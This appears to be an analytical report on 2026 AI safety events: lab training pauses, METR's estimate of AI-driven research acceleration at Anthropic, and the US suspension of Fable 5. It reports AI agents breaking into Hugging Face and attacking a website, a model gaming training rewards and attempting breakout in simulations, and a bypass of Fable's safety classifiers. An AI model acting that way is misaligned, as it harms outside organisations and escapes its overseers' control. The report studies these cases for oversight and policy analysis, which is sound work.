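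Anthropic used the pause to add a similar monitor to its higher-risk training environments. It also suspected that flaws in some environments were teaching models to misbehave. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training environments can cause this behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that they may have contributed.

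Outsiders can't judge the size of this pause, because Anthropic didn't say how many environments it affected or how much training it delayed. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, describes it as seemingly smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR, but it restarted most of the work before that review. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it added tests for it. People were therefore probably more reassured by clean audits from before July than they should have been.

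Anthropic had already responded privately to weaker signals. In February, it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that its most capable models did not need one if the right safeguards were in place. Anthropic didn't disclose its February and April measures until 31 August, so people who compared the two companies before then didn't know about them.

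Less is known about Meta. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. He presented this as proof that a company can act alone, but a delay is hard to assess without the test results that led to it or the conditions for ending it.

### How quickly companies noticed and disclosed incidents

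Companies generally disclosed incidents soon after they discovered them. In some cases, discovery took much longer.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | Company found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Late July |
| Claude models' access to real systems | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI models' attack on a real website during an outside test | Before 29 July | 29 July | By 5 August |
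| OpenAI research model's internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |
| Reward gaming by Mythos Preview in training | February | February | 31 August |

The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's July report on the Claude incidents, and the 25 September date from the Press Trust of India. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. In the website case, OpenAI learned of the problem from Irregular, the company running the test. A rule requiring disclosure within days of discovery would not have made any of these companies notice the problems sooner.

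Better searches for incidents also make them look more common. OpenAI has reviewed past activity since July and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Without a date for each action, nobody can tell whether these actions were becoming more frequent or OpenAI was finding ones it had previously missed.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Pressure for a broader slowdown grew over the summer. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking for help to slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but a company that did so alone could lose to its rivals.

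On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made the case for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

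Amodei did not propose to stop training. He wanted capabilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

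Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. They can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument depends on companies using the time to learn. His forecast of 6 to 12 months is weaker, since one incident isn't enough to tell how quickly the potential damage is growing.

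Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He added that companies don't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who warned against letting a few companies control the process.

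President Trump rejected the idea. He had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." If AI's main danger is that China gets ahead, a slowdown by American companies alone could make things worse. Amodei tried to address this by pairing his plan with limits on chip exports to China, but the limits may make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to protect an American monopoly.

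Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the idea of a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang, like Amodei, has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Those incentives are strong for failures that would drive away customers, but much weaker for harm to everyone else. In the earlier example, a developer that bore only a tenth of the damage would release a model even with a nearly 50% chance of serious harm. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that pacing does not go far enough and called for an indefinite international moratorium.

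### Whether pauses serve reputation

Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position could gain from limits that hold back its rivals.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said the company had voluntarily delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was too slow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)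 adds that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work but that smaller research runs continued.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk, in an October filing, before Amodei presented it as safety leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products on time. But the filing is also evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

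Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that the delay was a publicity stunt. Publicity also can't easily explain the February and April measures, which Anthropic kept private for months. The announcement of a pause, like the announcement of Mythos in April, is weak evidence on its own of either danger or sincerity. The embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic, could provide better evidence if they are free to publish their findings.

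### Which responses were proportionate

A short pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. If the pause does 0.1 units of harm and the possible loss is 20, it only has to lower the probability of that loss by half a percentage point. OpenAI's first pause probably met this standard, because its agents had attacked real companies and it had not been monitoring much of their activity. The wider September pause was even easier to justify because the new controls had just failed. Anthropic's halt to hacking evaluations was also proportionate, because it reduced testing only briefly and the tests had harmed outsiders.

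The restarts are harder to judge. OpenAI published too little in August to show that its controls were ready. The controls failed in September, which suggests that they were not ready, although even a justified restart can go wrong. Better evidence supported the October restart, but no outsider had confirmed the repairs.

OpenAI's response in early July may have been too weak. That depends on whether staff could have recognised the outage as a sign that agents were escaping their controls, which is much easier to see in hindsight.

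Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was reasonable if the reports are accurate, but outsiders don't know how often the model exceeded its authority, so they can't say whether stronger safeguards would have been enough. They can't judge Meta's delay or Anthropic's pause of training environments either, because neither company published how serious the problem was or how much work it held back. Anthropic's six-week delay is reversible and may have few drawbacks, but whether it was long enough depends on safety standards that the company sets and assesses itself.

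## A case in detail: is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI increasingly helps build its successors. AI research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of better AI. At a factor of 2, a company makes two years of progress in one and has half as long to find the dangers of each new level of ability. Nobody can observe the factor directly, because nobody knows how fast the same company would have progressed without AI. During 2026, Anthropic and METR looked for evidence of it in staff surveys, code output and benchmark scores, and the resulting figures ranged from about 1.5 to 12.

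### A conclusion with weak support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

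In May, METR concluded that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's argument. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. This omission became more important as the year went on.

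METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But METR's own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic's belief was therefore about right, but its survey was weak evidence for it. A company that relies on such a survey may not notice when its conclusion stops being true.

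### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

METR knew from its own research that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, believing it was 1.25 times their usual speed when it was about 0.84 times.

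METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February.

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI now seemed to save time, but neither of the later intervals excludes an effect of zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

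A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it saves the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and 18 hours on each of the other three. AI saves about 30% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some away. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't easily tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably helped more than the results show, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The selection problem also grows as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomised trials are becoming harder to run as the effect becomes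 more important.

The first trial is a reason to discount AI companies' reports of higher productivity, but not to ignore them. An earlier system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, had reported that the median heavy user felt twice as productive. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one commenter replied "I basically just don't believe it" and cited METR's trial. But if those users overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the trial's participants, they were still working about 1.3 times as fast.

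METR (2026) takes a similar view of its own survey of technical workers, calling surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Surveys are cheap to run and can cover questions that researchers have no other practical way to study.

### What Anthropic reported from April to October

In April, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, if this were true, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post called a fourfold gain very unlikely, but said that one would justify a radical change of forecast.

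Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this was almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that it still implied that researchers were getting more than twice as much done. A standard economic formula shows why that could be true:

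research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is the importance of code relative to everything else a researcher does. If s is one half and other work doesn't change, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 times as much research. This result depends on Kwa's assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold and research output doubles. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

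Even if researchers work twice as fast, the company may not progress twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a team with twice as many ideas may have to test them on the same number of chips.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold, because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements in its models. It was reasonable for Anthropic to become less confident as the tests became less informative.

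Anthropic introduced another measure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that humans lead, so the actual speedup could be higher.

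Two system cards gave direct estimates of the acceleration. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, released on 22 September, put it at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7, according to Infobae. Neither figure is far from a doubling, which Anthropic said in August it did not believe it had reached.

### What METR found inside the company

Anthropic had asked METR to examine that August claim. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and figures on computing power, headcount and code. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

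METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this scale rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

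The estimate included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR said these models made its figure higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card.

The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly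 doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

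A new method can speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, so they don't explain why Anthropic sped up again a year later, but a similar advance could.

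If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it has sped up research by less than METR's headline figure. Other causes then account for about 0.18 of the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9. Without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times the old rate, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as that.

| Progress compared with the old rate | Progress without AI | AI research acceleration |
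|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

On these figures, Anthropic's August claim could still have been true in October, because its models were improving about twice as fast as before, but not necessarily twice as fast as they would have been without AI.

Staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If staff overestimated as much as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 8 times, but nobody knows whether this correction applies. Staff also told METR that AI mostly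 assisted researchers and didn't yet make major contributions on its own.

### What the public could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

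Readers can still learn something from METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR's team had expected diminishing returns and limited computing power to prevent a large acceleration, so the conclusion did not simply confirm what the team already believed. But METR admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of its team disagreed about it, so another team with the same access might have reached a somewhat different number.

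METR's independence also had limits. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is biased, but outsiders can't rule out bias by repeating the analysis.

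METR gave several reasons why its estimate might be wrong, all listed in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its summary. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, AI might soon take over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world impact. It could be too high because METR might have given too little weight to causes other than AI, the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

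Evidence from outside Anthropic doesn't settle which of these errors is larger. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were also quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI is much less capable in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures. Both findings could be right if models are improving very quickly at tidy tasks and more slowly at messy ones. In that case,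 the 1.9 overstates how much faster Anthropic's models are becoming useful.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The exact number matters because Anthropic had tied new safeguards to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches it when both of these conditions hold:

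1. The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

By that point, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In its share-listing document, published a few days before METR's report, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

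Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The second condition is easy to satisfy, since the policy requires only that AI be a plausible main cause and METR considered it the probable one. It is much less clear whether Anthropic met the first. Treating METR's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR warned that the earlier rate it used might have been unusually slow. On the other hand, a doubling that Anthropic only expects also counts, and METR had seen no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months.

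The evidence therefore supports "may well have crossed" better than "has crossed". This difference should hardly matter for safeguards. At a probability of 40%, a measure is worthwhile if it costs less than 40% of the loss it would prevent, and better security and monitoring would very probably meet that standard. Anthropic had activated biology safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out a danger, and by the same reasoning it should have treated the research threshold as crossed.

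It arguably should have done so earlier. In a separate report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

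Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

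McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that explaining the cause of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. This concern is reasonable for technical details but is a weaker reason for keeping the evidence from every outsider, since Anthropic could show it in confidence to a government or a second group of reviewers.

### What doubled progress would imply

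Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her main argument is that if AI has doubled the company's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which was growing no faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole increase. To double the total, methods would have to improve three times as fast if computing power had supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it had supplied a third. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and the share of it that came from AI are uncertain.

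Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in research labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so a 2 to 3 times speed-up in methods requires a 4 to 9 times speed-up in labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported.

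The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour accounts for two thirds of the research effort instead of half, the factor of 4 to 9 falls to between about 3 and 5. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10. Her calculation makes the staff polls seem less absurd, but it can't confirm them.

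She also warns that the acceleration could compound, with each model helping to build the next one sooner, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck, which leaves this possible, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final assessment. A one-off improvement would also produce a single change in the rate of progress. Compounding would require the rate to keep rising, and the public evidence covers only about a year since the change.

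### Who should have been surprised

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, changed his view only slightly after the report, because he had already expected something like it. He argued that people who changed their views a lot were probably right to do so, but that this showed they had made a mistake earlier. Others had expected less, he said, citing METR's own team and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

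A large update doesn't by itself reveal a mistake. Suppose METR was six times as likely to reach its conclusion if Anthropic's progress had doubled as if it had not. Someone who had thought a doubling 20% likely should then go to 60%, and someone who had thought it 70% likely should go to 93%. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore about whether 20% was too low before the report appeared.

Much of the relevant information was already public. Before METR published, Anthropic had reported the eightfold increase in code in June, its growing doubts in August, and the estimates of 1.5 and 1.7. The unreleased models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who still expected 1.2 at the end of October and moved to 1.9 in November would have underreacted by ignoring most of the available evidence.

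But those earlier figures came from a company that was preparing to sell shares and, as METR's May review had found, had a poor record of measuring this quantity. Readers could reasonably discount them until someone independent had seen the data. METR's report added three unreleased models and a reason to trust the numbers Anthropic had already published. For readers who had doubted Anthropic, that reason was probably the more important contribution, and it justified a substantial change in their views even though the estimate had barely changed.

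The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 is poor evidence of underreaction. Repeated revisions in one direction can reveal underreaction, but here the speed-up itself may have been growing, and the later estimates drew on newer models. The three estimates also don't independently confirm each other, because they all came from Anthropic's data on many of the same models.

Greenblatt's forecast is easier to judge than Mowshowitz's expectation because it is a number. It looks too low, but by less than a comparison with 1.9 suggests. If he was forecasting the effect of AI alone, his figure should be compared with about 1.6, and the lower end of METR's range implies only 1.2. METR's report should have led him to raise his estimate, but not to conclude that he had been wrong. Mowshowitz wrote that a doubling had "obviously" been happening, but without an earlier numerical estimate, nobody can tell whether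 he had predicted the evidence better or had been more worried from the start.

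## Government action on individual models

Officials usually know less about a model than METR knew about Anthropic's research, and they often have less time. In 2026 the US government had to respond to Claude Mythos Preview in April, its successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Each time, much of what it knew came from companies with a stake in the decision.

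### Claude Mythos Preview and the bank meeting

After Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about financial stability. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball cites the meeting as a sign that the government took the danger seriously. He adds that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

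Everyone involved in the meeting and the companies' decisions had heard the same claims from Anthropic, so neither independently confirms those claims. A company might also join Glasswing simply to get a useful tool early. But Glasswing's members could try the model themselves, so their opinion of it is better evidence than the bank meeting.

Calling the meeting was reasonable even on weak evidence. It didn't commit the banks to anything, and they needed to repair their software anyway. If the meeting and the checks that followed cost $10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion loss would have been enough to justify them.

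Other governments mostly wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic's claims about the flaws Mythos found had alarmed regulators around the world, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Britain could test the model through AISI. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that Germany had no such institute, so it moved to set one up and demanded access. Anthropic discussed sharing the model with a few organisations in India but had not done so by June.

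By May, the US Commerce Department was deciding who could use Mythos. This was much more burdensome than a meeting, because it kept the model from people who wanted to defend their own systems, and they could not recover the lost weeks even if the government granted access later. thezvi believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic was willing to share the model with Germany and that the US government was refusing. He also rejected the White House's explanation that it was denying wider access because of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's head of Glasswing said that computing power had never limited the rollout.

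Better information was fairly easy to get. The security company XBOW tested Mythos and found it extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at confirming that a flaw could be exploited. The model also tended to overstate the practical importance of what it found, so any count of serious flaws based on its own ratings would be too high. A bank would want to know this before deciding how many engineers to move to repairs.

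### Why an expected result can still change policy

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. AISI's results put it above the trend for hacking, but people had forecast for years that AI would hack at an expert level, and the plan had covered the problem.

Ball nevertheless concluded that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work. A government that cannot check such a model's safeguards has a problem to solve even if it expected the model.

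Ball rejected the two most forceful solutions. Nationalising the developers would cut them off from global talent and capital, and foreign nationals make up as much as half of their research staff. A licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration would have to understand an impossibly wide range of risks, and would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. He preferred a national transparency standard, more money for government testing, and a network of private organisations that would inspect developers and verify their safety claims.

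His proposal would give officials better evidence, but it includes little guidance on what to do when an inspection finds something alarming. Two months later, officials had to make that decision in about a day.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

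| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells Bessent about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
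| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had found the bypass while testing Fable. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call on another subject with White House officials, who urged him to tell Bessent. Jassy stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

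Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. Administration officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the government gave the company 90 minutes and had not mentioned a national security threat before. Both accounts could be roughly true if officials argued for a day without explaining their concern and then set a deadline. Officials were also worried before Amazon called, since the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

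In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. When Amodei told Lutnick the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

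### A new use of export law

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published by Mondaq, lawyers at Mayer Brown describe several ways the order stretched these powers. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department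 did not clearly have that power. Although the intelligence regulation names particular countries, the order applied to all foreigners, including those in allied countries.

A company that had used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The law firm did not dismiss the security concern, because the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

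The choice of law also affected how much anyone learned about the reasons for the restrictions. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick's letter gave no reason for them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says the letter gave no details and the company had received only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Anthropic supported giving governments the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

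### How strong Amazon's evidence was

Amazon's researchers had found that Fable would identify software flaws when they worded the request in a certain way. In one case, it also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

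Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and an outsider who had read Amazon's report, supported it. *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her as saying that the method, which also needed several manual steps, "should never have triggered an export control."

The bypass was weak evidence of a serious hole in Fable's safeguards because testers can find a narrow bypass in almost any model. Suppose officials initially thought there was a 10% chance of a serious hole. If there was one, Amazon would almost certainly have found some kind of bypass. If Amazon also had a 90% chance of finding one in a well-protected model, the discovery should have raised the officials' estimate only to 11%. If they wrongly assumed that Amazon's chance with a well-protected model was only 10%, their estimate would have risen to about 53%. Officials who heard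 only that a company had "jailbroken" Anthropic's most dangerous model could easily have made that mistake.

Government officials may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass, although the reason for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China. If the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from older models, any use of it by the group would mainly show that the group was interested in hacking.

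### What a day of testing could have shown

The suspension did a lot of harm for a response to such weak evidence. It took a popular model from its users and a hacking tool from the people repairing important software. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that it could also lead foreign governments and companies to avoid depending on American AI. Such a loss of trust would be harder to reverse than the order itself, which the government could lift with one letter.

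Comparing Fable with older models would have shown whether they could detect the same flaws, which was the most important missing fact. The comparison didn't take long, since Anthropic had found by the evening of the order that other public models could detect them. Suppose an 18-day suspension causes a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a dangerous Fable online for that long causes a loss of 20. If officials thought Fable was 10% likely to be dangerous, the average loss from leaving it online would be 2 units, so they should prefer the suspension.

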